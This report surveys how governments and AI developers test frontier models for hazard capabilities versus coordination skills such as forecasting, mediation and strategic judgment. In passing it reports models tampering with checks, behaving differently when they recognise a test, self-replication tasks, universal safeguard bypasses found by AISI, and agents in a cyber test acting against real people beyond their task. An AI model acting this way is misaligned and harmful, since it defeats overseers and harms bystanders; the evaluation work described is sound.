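# The imbalance between testing AI for hazards and testing AI for coordination skills

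## How AI capabilities are tested and what counts as a coordination skill

Governments and AI developers regularly test advanced AI models for hazard capabilities, which are skills that could enable severe harm. The main ones are in biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and acting without human control. No comparable official programme tests the same models for coordination skills, which help people or states foresee problems and reach or keep agreements. Nonprofits, companies and academics measure some of these skills, which include forecasting, mediation and strategic judgment. Whether the imbalance is a mistake or a sensible order of priorities depends partly on what tests of coordination skills can measure.

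Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in writing. Models connected to tools can also run code, search the web and work through long tasks, and are then called agents. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading systems before their developers release them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, works on open questions in AI measurement, as Keller, Steed and Bergman explain in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also test their own models under a safety framework, a published policy that names hazard capabilities, sets thresholds for them and states what the company will do when a model crosses one.

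### How testers build a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. It consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring method, and changing any of these can change the result. Testers choose a skill, write tasks, measure how well people do on them, get the best performance they can from the model, and score it. They repeat this process for each new model.

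*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers first decide why they are testing, then define the exact skill and what falls outside it, and then justify the claim that their tasks measure that skill and not a related one. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), through which nine countries and the European Union pool their testing methods.

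Evaluators choose hazard tests mostly by starting from the harm they want to prevent. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes a cyber programme that begins with scenarios of serious harm, which the institute develops with security agencies. Its staff list the capabilities a model would need to bring about each scenario, then write tasks to test them, with difficulty rising to roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies a similar rule, that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Evaluators could identify useful coordination skills in the same way. A model's forecasts would help a foreign ministry a good deal if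 poor foresight had held it back, and much less if it already had good forecasts and ignored them.

The tasks in a capability test have to be hard enough to distinguish between models. Once the leading models all score near the top, the test is "saturated" and no longer measures further improvement. The tasks also have to be new to the model, since a model trained on the questions may answer from memory. Testers reduce that risk by keeping questions or answers private.

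A score of 10% could be poor or excellent depending on how well people do, so testers use a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses working time as its baseline. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. A different group of people would give a different baseline, so the requirements in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and the conditions under which they worked.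 Good baselines are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two specialist attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into tools, prompts and further training to get the best performance from a model. It can matter more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, exploited 5% of the software flaws in a certain class. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, shows that a larger computing budget can also improve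 results. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, at which a recent model would succeed four times in five. The estimate was about 40 minutes when the model could use 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each task, and about four hours when it could use 50 million.

A success proves that a model has a skill, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations give a lower bound on capability and never an upper one. This affects any comparison between hazards and coordination skills. If testers spend months eliciting a model's cyber attack skills and an afternoon eliciting its mediation skills, the scores will reflect the difference in effort as well as any difference in skill.

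Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions whose results they report. NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, as a rule of thumb 70 to 80% for tuning, and the rest, kept unseen until the end, for the published result.

A script can easily score a task with a checkable result, such as a program that runs. For open-ended answers, testers write a rubric stating what an answer must contain to earn each grade, and people or another language model apply it. NAAIMES advises testers to check a model's grading against human grading on a representative sample. It also warns that automating can lead testers to favour skills that a machine can score over the ones they care about. A high score can also mislead, because models sometimes look up the answers online or tamper with the checks, and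 may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Testers keep the grading fixed for later models, so that changes in grading don't affect the comparison. Testing is slow even with everything in place. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run each of its tasks six times for every model, around a thousand runs in all, and check the suspicious runs by hand.

### The main kinds of test

Tests differ chiefly in how much of the real activity they reproduce.

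- Question sets put many questions to a model and compare its replies with known answers.
- Agent tasks give a model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network, and check whether it gets there.
- In expert probing, specialists work with the model by hand to see how much useful help they can get out of it.
- An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who do not, on the same task.
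- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR timed people on each task. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish one in much less than two hours. The horizon also holds only for tasks like those in the test, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models reliably, and METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. An update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*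 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's exact time horizons are less reliable than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

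Uplift studies come closest to measuring what policymakers want to know, which is how much difference a model makes to people. But their results depend heavily on which outcome the testers choose. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Both studies tested biological skill, but writing a plan is different from carrying it out, just as drafting a well-phrased proposal in mediation is different from reaching a settlement.

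### Forecasting, mediation and strategic judgment

Forecasting that testers can score means giving the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Over many questions, a good forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A question "resolves", meaning its answer is known, when the event happens or the date passes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a public forecasting test, includes some questions that resolve after seven days and others that take ten years.

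The Brier score is the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. For a single question it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, so the forecast of 0.8 scores worse. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

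The rule leaves no room for gaming by exaggeration or by caution. If a forecaster believes that the chance of the event is *p*, the score he or she should expect from announcing *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. The best policy is to announce what one believes. The same formula shows why one event proves so little. If the true chance in the example was 0.7, the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 were equally far off, and each had an expected score of 0.22. Luck alone turned that into 0.04 and 0.16. Over hundreds of questions luck mostly averages out.

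Another advantage of questions about the future is that no model can have memorised the answers, because there are none yet. Karger and colleagues built their test around this. For human baselines, they survey members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Long-range questions are the weak point, because a ten-year forecast made in 2026 gets its final score in 2036, when nobody will be using the model that made it.

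Mediation means helping the parties to a dispute reach an agreement that they will keep. A tester can see by the end of the talks whether they have agreed, but it may take years to find out whether the agreement lasts. A mediator can, for instance, press an exhausted party into terms that it will later break. Even a lasting agreement doesn't prove that the mediator was skilled, because the parties might have settled without help, and easy disputes settle more often than hard ones. A tester could address this by randomly assigning similar disputes to either an AI mediator or the usual procedure, which would amount to an uplift study. That is feasible for small claims or quarrels between neighbours, which are numerous, but there are too few border wars to test mediation of them this way.

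Counting signed agreements also fails to distinguish fair deals from bad ones. Mediation overlaps with persuasion, which AISI studies as a risk under the heading of human influence, and a model that can bring two sides together can presumably also talk one of them into a bad deal. A fair test therefore has to examine the terms and what the parties think of them afterwards, and a script cannot score either of these. Most jobs share this difficulty to some degree. METR points out that they tend to involve other people and kinds of success that no algorithm can score, and it found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by algorithm.

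Strategic judgment means choosing well when the outcome depends on what others will do, as when a government must decide whether to respond to a rival's troop movements or wait. The right choice often remains unknown, even decades later. If the government waits and the rival withdraws, nobody learns what a show of force would have done. Luck can also make a sound decision end badly or a reckless one end well, and real crises are too few and too different for luck to average out as it does in forecasting.

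Testers can use substitutes for an answer key, but these have drawbacks. They can count wins in a game with fixed rules, though the rules leave out much of what makes a real crisis hard. They can ask the model what the rival will do next, which tests forecasting again. Or they can have experts grade the model's reasoning, but then the score measures agreement with those experts. METR's November 2026 update used human grading for a related skill, judgment in research. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Judgment in research differs from statecraft, so the result is weak evidence about strategy, but it shows that a test can be run without an answer key if people accept the graders.

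Poor feedback may make an AI's abilities harder to elicit as well as harder to score. In AISI's experiments, extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and helped little where feedback was weak or absent. A mediator who will not know for years whether the terms hold has little or no feedback to work with, and neither does an adviser in a crisis. Testers of these two skills therefore cannot count on extra computing to bring out hidden ability, as they often can in cyber tests.

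However, official testers do not choose capabilities only by how easy they are to score. Cyber attack is easy to score because an exploit either works or fails. Because the stakes are high, they also test biology, even though they cannot safely carry out the harm in question and must rely on written protocols and partial laboratory work. Forecasting has a scoring rule as clear as any in cybersecurity, yet it has no official test of its own. Difficulty of measurement may help explain the neglect of mediation and strategic judgment, but it cannot explain the omission of forecasting.

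## What governments and AI developers test

AISI has the fullest public record of official testing. It began evaluating leading models in November 2023, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on work with more than 30 of them. In its research agenda, AISI divides the dangers it studies into six areas:

- cyber misuse, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems
- dual-use science, chiefly chemistry and biology that could serve either research or weapons
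- criminal misuse, such as fraud
- autonomous systems that escape human control or do harm without meaningful oversight
- societal resilience, which covers problems that appear once many people and organisations rely on AI
- human influence, meaning manipulation, persuasion and deception

AISI chooses these six areas largely by how severe the possible harm is, and each is defined by something that could go wrong. Human influence is the closest to a coordination skill because persuasion and mediation overlap, but someone testing for it has no particular reason to check whether two hostile parties reached a fair agreement.

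### What AISI has measured

AISI tests models in biology and chemistry with a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, which AISI uses as its human baselines. A model first beat the biology baseline in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than that baseline, or roughly 61% of the available marks, so the test could still measure improvement long after models had overtaken the specialists.

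Answering questions is quite different from doing laboratory work, so AISI also asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a grade below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one component the experiment needs. AISI checked the grading by testing some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

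AISI also ran the study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible virus-recovery protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so the change in the success rate depends on how many people would succeed without a model. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with a model would have, compared with about 82% if half of the internet-only group had succeeded.

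Models do especially well at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. Every leading model that AISI was testing by late 2025 beat the experts at this, and the best scored almost 90% higher than they did. Models did worse at designing plasmids, the circular DNA molecules that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases, but they struggled to complete the design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

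To test autonomy, AISI measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers without help. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, and it thought models of that time were unlikely to be able to copy themselves outside the tests. It had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to.

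The cyber results changed fastest. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half of them, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete any task that usually requires more than ten years' experience. Models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months.

That estimate soon went out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. At that rate the horizon grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

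The direction of this trend is much more certain than the exact figures. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could not measure the limit of its ability. But the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar 4.2 months.

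AISI has kept building harder tests as models improve. It uses short cyber tasks and also cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack takes many steps. The two ranges it was using in May 2026 imitated small, undefended company networks, and the attacker started with some access to the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one range in six of ten attempts. It completed the other range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

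By December AISI had a much tougher range called Zero Energy. Its network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and the designers had planted no way in, so a model had to find a route they had missed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both Astra models solved the range, the hardest AISI had built. The public versions have safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get from them.

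This steady replacement of tests accounts for much of the imbalance. A single exam in mediation or forecasting, however good, would soon be too easy or too old to compare one generation of models with the next. AISI also works on elicitation. In one case, its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as much computing to reach a 25% success rate.

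AISI's staff spend much of their time testing things other than capability. They try to bypass the safeguards that developers put on their models, and by late 2025 they had found, for every system they had tested, a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The staff also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had done badly on purpose. They found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though a few noticed the test and behaved differently.

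The societal work uses methods closer to those needed to test mediation. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about their use of chatbots and ran randomised trials comparing AI with internet search as a source of political information. The two had almost the same effect on what people knew. AISI has also run large experiments on persuasion, in which people talk to a model and report their opinions before and after. It could use the same skills to study mediation, at least in small disputes, by having a model mediate between two people who disagree and recording whether they settle.

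AISI's list of posts, which has nearly a hundred entries from February 2024 to late October 2026, gives a rough picture of its interests. Ten of the 41 entries from 2026 have "cyber" in the title. No title in the whole list mentions forecasting, mediation or strategic judgment. A paper can contain a test that its title omits, but if AISI tested these skills as regularly as it tests cyber skills, they would probably show up in at least some titles.

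Two AISI projects come close to being exceptions. In February 2026, AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, so AISI sometimes measures a benefit for its own sake. As of late 2025, AISI also planned to test how well models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. This is a narrow kind of forecasting, and the scoring rules used for other forecasts could apply to it. But the test is meant to show how far AI speeds up science, and a model that predicts chemical reactions well may be no better than other models at predicting a ceasefire.

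Official testing also gives AISI influence that an outside group rarely has. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings reach AI companies, security agencies and policymakers. Hazard testing therefore has an advantage over coordination testing beyond the number of tests, because a worrying cyber result has an established route to people who can act on it.

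Hazard testing has also come to require more safeguards and staff time. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Most testing resumed around the start of October.

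### The American centre and its partners

NIST has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Most of the centre's published work still uses the name CAISI.

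According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition in AI. This second task is not limited to hazards, so CAISI could apparently test forecasting without a new mandate if its leaders decided that better forecasting gave an advantage in that competition.

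CAISI needs developers' consent for early access to their models. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

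CAISI's figure of 40 can't be added to AISI's figures because CAISI counts each assessment of a model as one evaluation, even if it includes many tests. AISI's "80+ automated evaluations" are separate tests in a single field, and it can run all of them on every new model.

Other parts of the US government take part through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which began in November 2024. Its first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities,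 "and more". Military testing could well cover strategic judgment, but the announcement does not go into that much detail.

Much of what CAISI has published in 2026 concerns Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July it assessed Kimi K3 with AISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models in cyber skills. In separate tests that month, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the leading models. The gap had been six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

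Officials who want to know whether Chinese models are catching up at cyber attack have an estimate in months. For coordination skills such as forecasting, they have to use ForecastBench or another outside test, and nobody outside government can make the comparison from official figures.

The newest American test also measures cyber capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a framework for testing advanced models before release to see whether they can carry out cyber attacks. President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June, and companies can decline to take part.

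Tests of useful skills may fit more naturally into procurement. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluations of AI that agencies want to buy. A buyer needs to know both whether a product is dangerous and whether it does its job. If the State Department wanted an AI system to help its analysts forecast unrest, testing the system's forecasts would be a normal part of the purchase. But the test would probably cover only the products offered to one department, so it would not track leading models from year to year.

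### What developers and the European code track

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold in cyber if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

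OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. It said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then a forthcoming model, because of strong early test results.

Safety frameworks leave out coordination skills largely because the frameworks are meant to identify when a model needs more safeguards or a delayed release, as when it crosses a cyber threshold. A threshold for mediation would have no obvious use, since a company that found its model to be an excellent mediator would not hold it back for that reason and would more likely advertise the result. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks these skills are unimportant.

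Developers also report useful skills when they launch products. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the leading model in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. "Professional work" is broad enough to include some negotiation or planning. But these scores differ from official testing because a company can drop a test from its next launch if the result is disappointing.

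The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to putting a coordination skill on an official list. Companies that sign it must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify these and any other serious risks, they must also consider a longer list of capabilities that might contribute, one of which is long-term planning, forecasting or strategising.

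The official European code lists forecasting and strategic judgment as possible sources of danger. A model that can predict what its overseers will do is better able to get around them. The code does not require a company to publish a forecasting score, or even to test forecasting separately. A company could consider the skill as one part of an assessment of loss of control.

If a company did test forecasting for that reason, much of the work would also serve the other purpose. Testers would use the same questions, human baseline and Brier score whether they were worried about a model outwitting its overseers or hoped that it would warn a ministry of a war. A regulator would still need further tests for danger, such as whether the model can predict the behaviour of the people monitoring it, and a ministry would want to know whether its analysts made better decisions with the forecasts.

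The code's list does not include mediation. The closest entries are persuasion, deception, and a tendency for AI systems to collude, fail to coordinate or come into conflict with each other. A test of that tendency would examine how AI systems behave towards one another, not how well they help people agree.

| Body or document | Hazard capabilities it names | Forecasting | Mediation | Strategic judgment |
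|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI research agenda | Cyber, dual-use science, crime, autonomy, human influence | Not among the six areas | Not among the six areas | Not among the six areas |
| CAISI mandate (NIST) | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Not named; a general duty to assess capabilities might cover it | Not named | Not named; the same duty might cover it |
| TRAINS taskforce (NIST) | Nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber, infrastructure | Not named | Not named | Not named; military testing might cover it |
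| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyber, manipulation | Named as a possible source of risk | Not named | "Strategising" named as a possible source of risk |

### How much the public record can establish

Neither AISI nor CAISI has announced a regular programme that tests leading models for forecasting, mediation or strategic judgment. Such a programme could exist without being public, because governments keep part of their testing secret. AISI states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. CAISI's mandate puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may be running classified ones.

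Secrecy explains some gaps better than others. AISI hides the content of its most dangerous biology tests, but it discloses that they exist and summarises the results. A forecasting test contains little that could help a criminal, so AISI would have less reason to conceal one. But a defence or intelligence agency that relied on a model to predict a rival's behaviour would not want the rival to know how accurate the model was or on which subjects it failed.

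A secret testing programme is most plausible for strategic judgment, which obviously interests armed forces, and quite plausible for forecasting. It is least plausible for mediation, particularly in family, workplace and commercial disputes, where a government would gain little from hiding the results.

Whether secret tests would correct the imbalance depends on who needs the information. They might help a president's advisers judge how far to trust a model's forecast, but they would not help a court decide whether to let an AI system mediate small claims, or help two governments find a system they could both trust. Those uses require someone to publish the test and its results, as AISI does with its cyber attack tests.

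The size of the imbalance is also hard to express as a single number. Counting tests would exaggerate it, because one good forecasting test can hold hundreds of questions, while AISI's cyber suite needs many tasks to cover separate skills. A fairer comparison is how consistently each skill has been measured over time. AISI can trace models' progress at cyber attack from 2023 to December 2026, with human baselines for part of that work and harder tests added as the old ones became too easy. Neither institute has published even the first measurement of a comparable series for any of the three coordination skills.

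## The case for testing coordination skills officially

Three arguments support official tests of coordination skills. Governments cannot plan around AI abilities they do not measure. A helpful ability is worth much more if it arrives before the danger it could help with. And developers improve what they can score, so a good test of mediation or forecasting would lead to better AI mediators and forecasters. Different people have made these arguments, mostly while discussing topics broader than official testing, and only some of what they want requires a government to do the testing.

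### What governments cannot see

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and traffic, instead of convening experts each time the technology surprised them. One purpose was early warning of "risk or opportunity". The paper came out two years before AISI began testing models, and governments have since built a good part of the warning system for risk.

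Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to track changes. Officials at a foreign ministry could try an AI negotiation assistant once to find out whether it is useful now. They would need repeated trials to learn how quickly such assistants are improving, and so whether to train staff to use them now or wait a year. British officials have an estimate of how quickly AI is improving at cyber attack, expressed as a doubling time.

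Monitoring two abilities side by side also shows whether one is advancing faster than the other. Whittlestone and Clark point out that if AI for attacking computers were developing much faster than AI for defending them, a government could act to improve the balance. Persuasion and mediation might form a similar pair, but AISI, which studies persuasion, has published no comparable figures on mediation.

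How much this matters depends on which decisions the figures would change. For example, governments sometimes reject an agreement that they would all prefer, because none of them trusts the others to comply and none will open its secrets to inspectors. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, suggests that an AI intermediary could examine the confidential records and report only whether a party had kept its word. A test would help negotiators decide whether to rely on such a system. They would never propose the agreement if the system worked but they did not know it, and they might sign a treaty that the other side could break unnoticed if they wrongly believed that it worked.

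In *Design sketches* (2026), Forethought describes three tools for what it calls strategic awareness, and expects their main users to be governments, companies and other organisations. The first would turn a vague question about the future into precise questions whose answers can be checked, look up how often similar things have happened, and give probabilities. The second would help with scenario planning by simulating a situation hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the main actors and a "game master" judging the effects of their decisions. The third would analyse public information about a news event and suggest what the people involved stood to gain.

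Some of these tools are much easier to test than others. Developers can score a forecasting tool and improve it, but nobody can check a planner's scenario about 2030 until 2030. Forethought suggests running the planner on historical situations, checking its scenarios for consistency and comparing them with expert judgment, but accepts that these checks can't fully distinguish a real insight from a coherent story.

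Forethought also worries that people will trust the tools too much, so it wants someone to publish where they perform well and where they perform badly. This may be the most practical reason for a government to test them, since officials are likely to consult AI about the future whether or not anyone has tested it. The test would have to report results by subject. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on 900 routine questions and 0.30 on 100 questions about sudden crises. Its average of 0.12 looks excellent, but its score on crises is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

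A government could learn much of this from a public benchmark if its officials read it, but Whittlestone and Clark want governments to do a large part of the work themselves. In-house testers can choose tasks that match real policy decisions and share their expertise with other departments. A government that depends on outsiders also can't control how long a test continues. Amazon ran a robotics competition from 2015 to 2017 and then ended it. Whittlestone and Clark understand that it did so because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A government planning for automation would want to know that progress was slow.

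Supporters of official testing accept a mixed arrangement, in which governments set the objectives and outside researchers do some of the testing. Testing of face recognition developed roughly this way. In 2018 an academic project, Gender Shades, found that several companies' systems performed unevenly across gender and skin colour, and a year later NIST published results for more than a hundred systems.

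An official tester of coordination skills would add most by testing what outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models or forecasts that draw on classified reports. Early access to models is less urgent than it is for hazard testing, because a dangerous model can do harm on the day it comes out, while a ministry loses little by waiting a few weeks to learn how well a new model forecasts.

### Whether help arrives before the danger

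Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that speeding up a useful AI application by months could matter a great deal if it allowed an ability that reduces a risk to arrive before the ability that creates it. Automated negotiation, for example, might help AI companies or governments agree on an alternative to racing each other, but it would be much less useful once the race was over. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not expect speed-ups of decades, because companies will build most valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible.

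AI also progresses more in a few months than it used to. At the rate AISI estimated for cyber attack, models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months. If a negotiation tool lags six months behind the best general models, its users have a much weaker system than the people they might need to impose limits on.

The possible speed-up depends on how much companies want the application anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimate that it may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable uses, and many months or even years for neglected ones. Commercial bargaining looks like one of the profitable uses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that Walmart already uses automated systems to negotiate binding contracts with thousands of small suppliers. Few companies, however, can expect to earn much from mediating a ceasefire.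 A government that accepted this argument should therefore test the kinds of negotiation the market neglects.

The argument also depends on the helpful ability and the danger arriving at around the same time, and nobody knows either date in advance. If the ability would have arrived two years after the danger, bringing it forward by three months achieves little. And the ability has to be in use by the time the danger arrives, but getting people to use it can take much longer than building it.

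A hypothetical example shows why that delay matters. Suppose a dangerous ability will appear in month 24. A negotiation tool will be good enough in month 22, but a foreign ministry will need eight months to try it out and approve it, so the ministry will start using it in month 30, six months too late. A benchmark that speeds up development by three months would bring this forward only to month 27. If official tests also cut the approval time to three months, the ministry could start in month 22, two months before the dangerous ability appears.

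Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not ask for an official tester. Their approach is attractive partly because a single group can often build a useful tool or benchmark without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require a consensus. A good public benchmark would therefore be enough for the development stage. A government tester could matter more for adoption, since a ministry may trust results from its own institute more than a company's sales figures or a university's leaderboard.

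The argument has a weakness that official testing would not remove. A negotiation tool may help anyone who uses it, including a small group trying to gain power, so developing such tools faster could also make a danger arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this possibility, and the next section covers it.

### How a test becomes a training signal

A test can speed up development because developers can use its score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the developer gives the model the score as a reward, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, explains this connection in a proposal for tests of beneficial capabilities. BlueDot estimates that building a good evaluation is most of the work of building a training environment, because the test cases become practice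 cases and the scoring rubric becomes the reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with haggling. Their task has a buyer and a seller, both language models, who bargain over a real product from an online catalogue. The buyer has a secret budget *B* and the seller a secret cost *C*. If they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's score is

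*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

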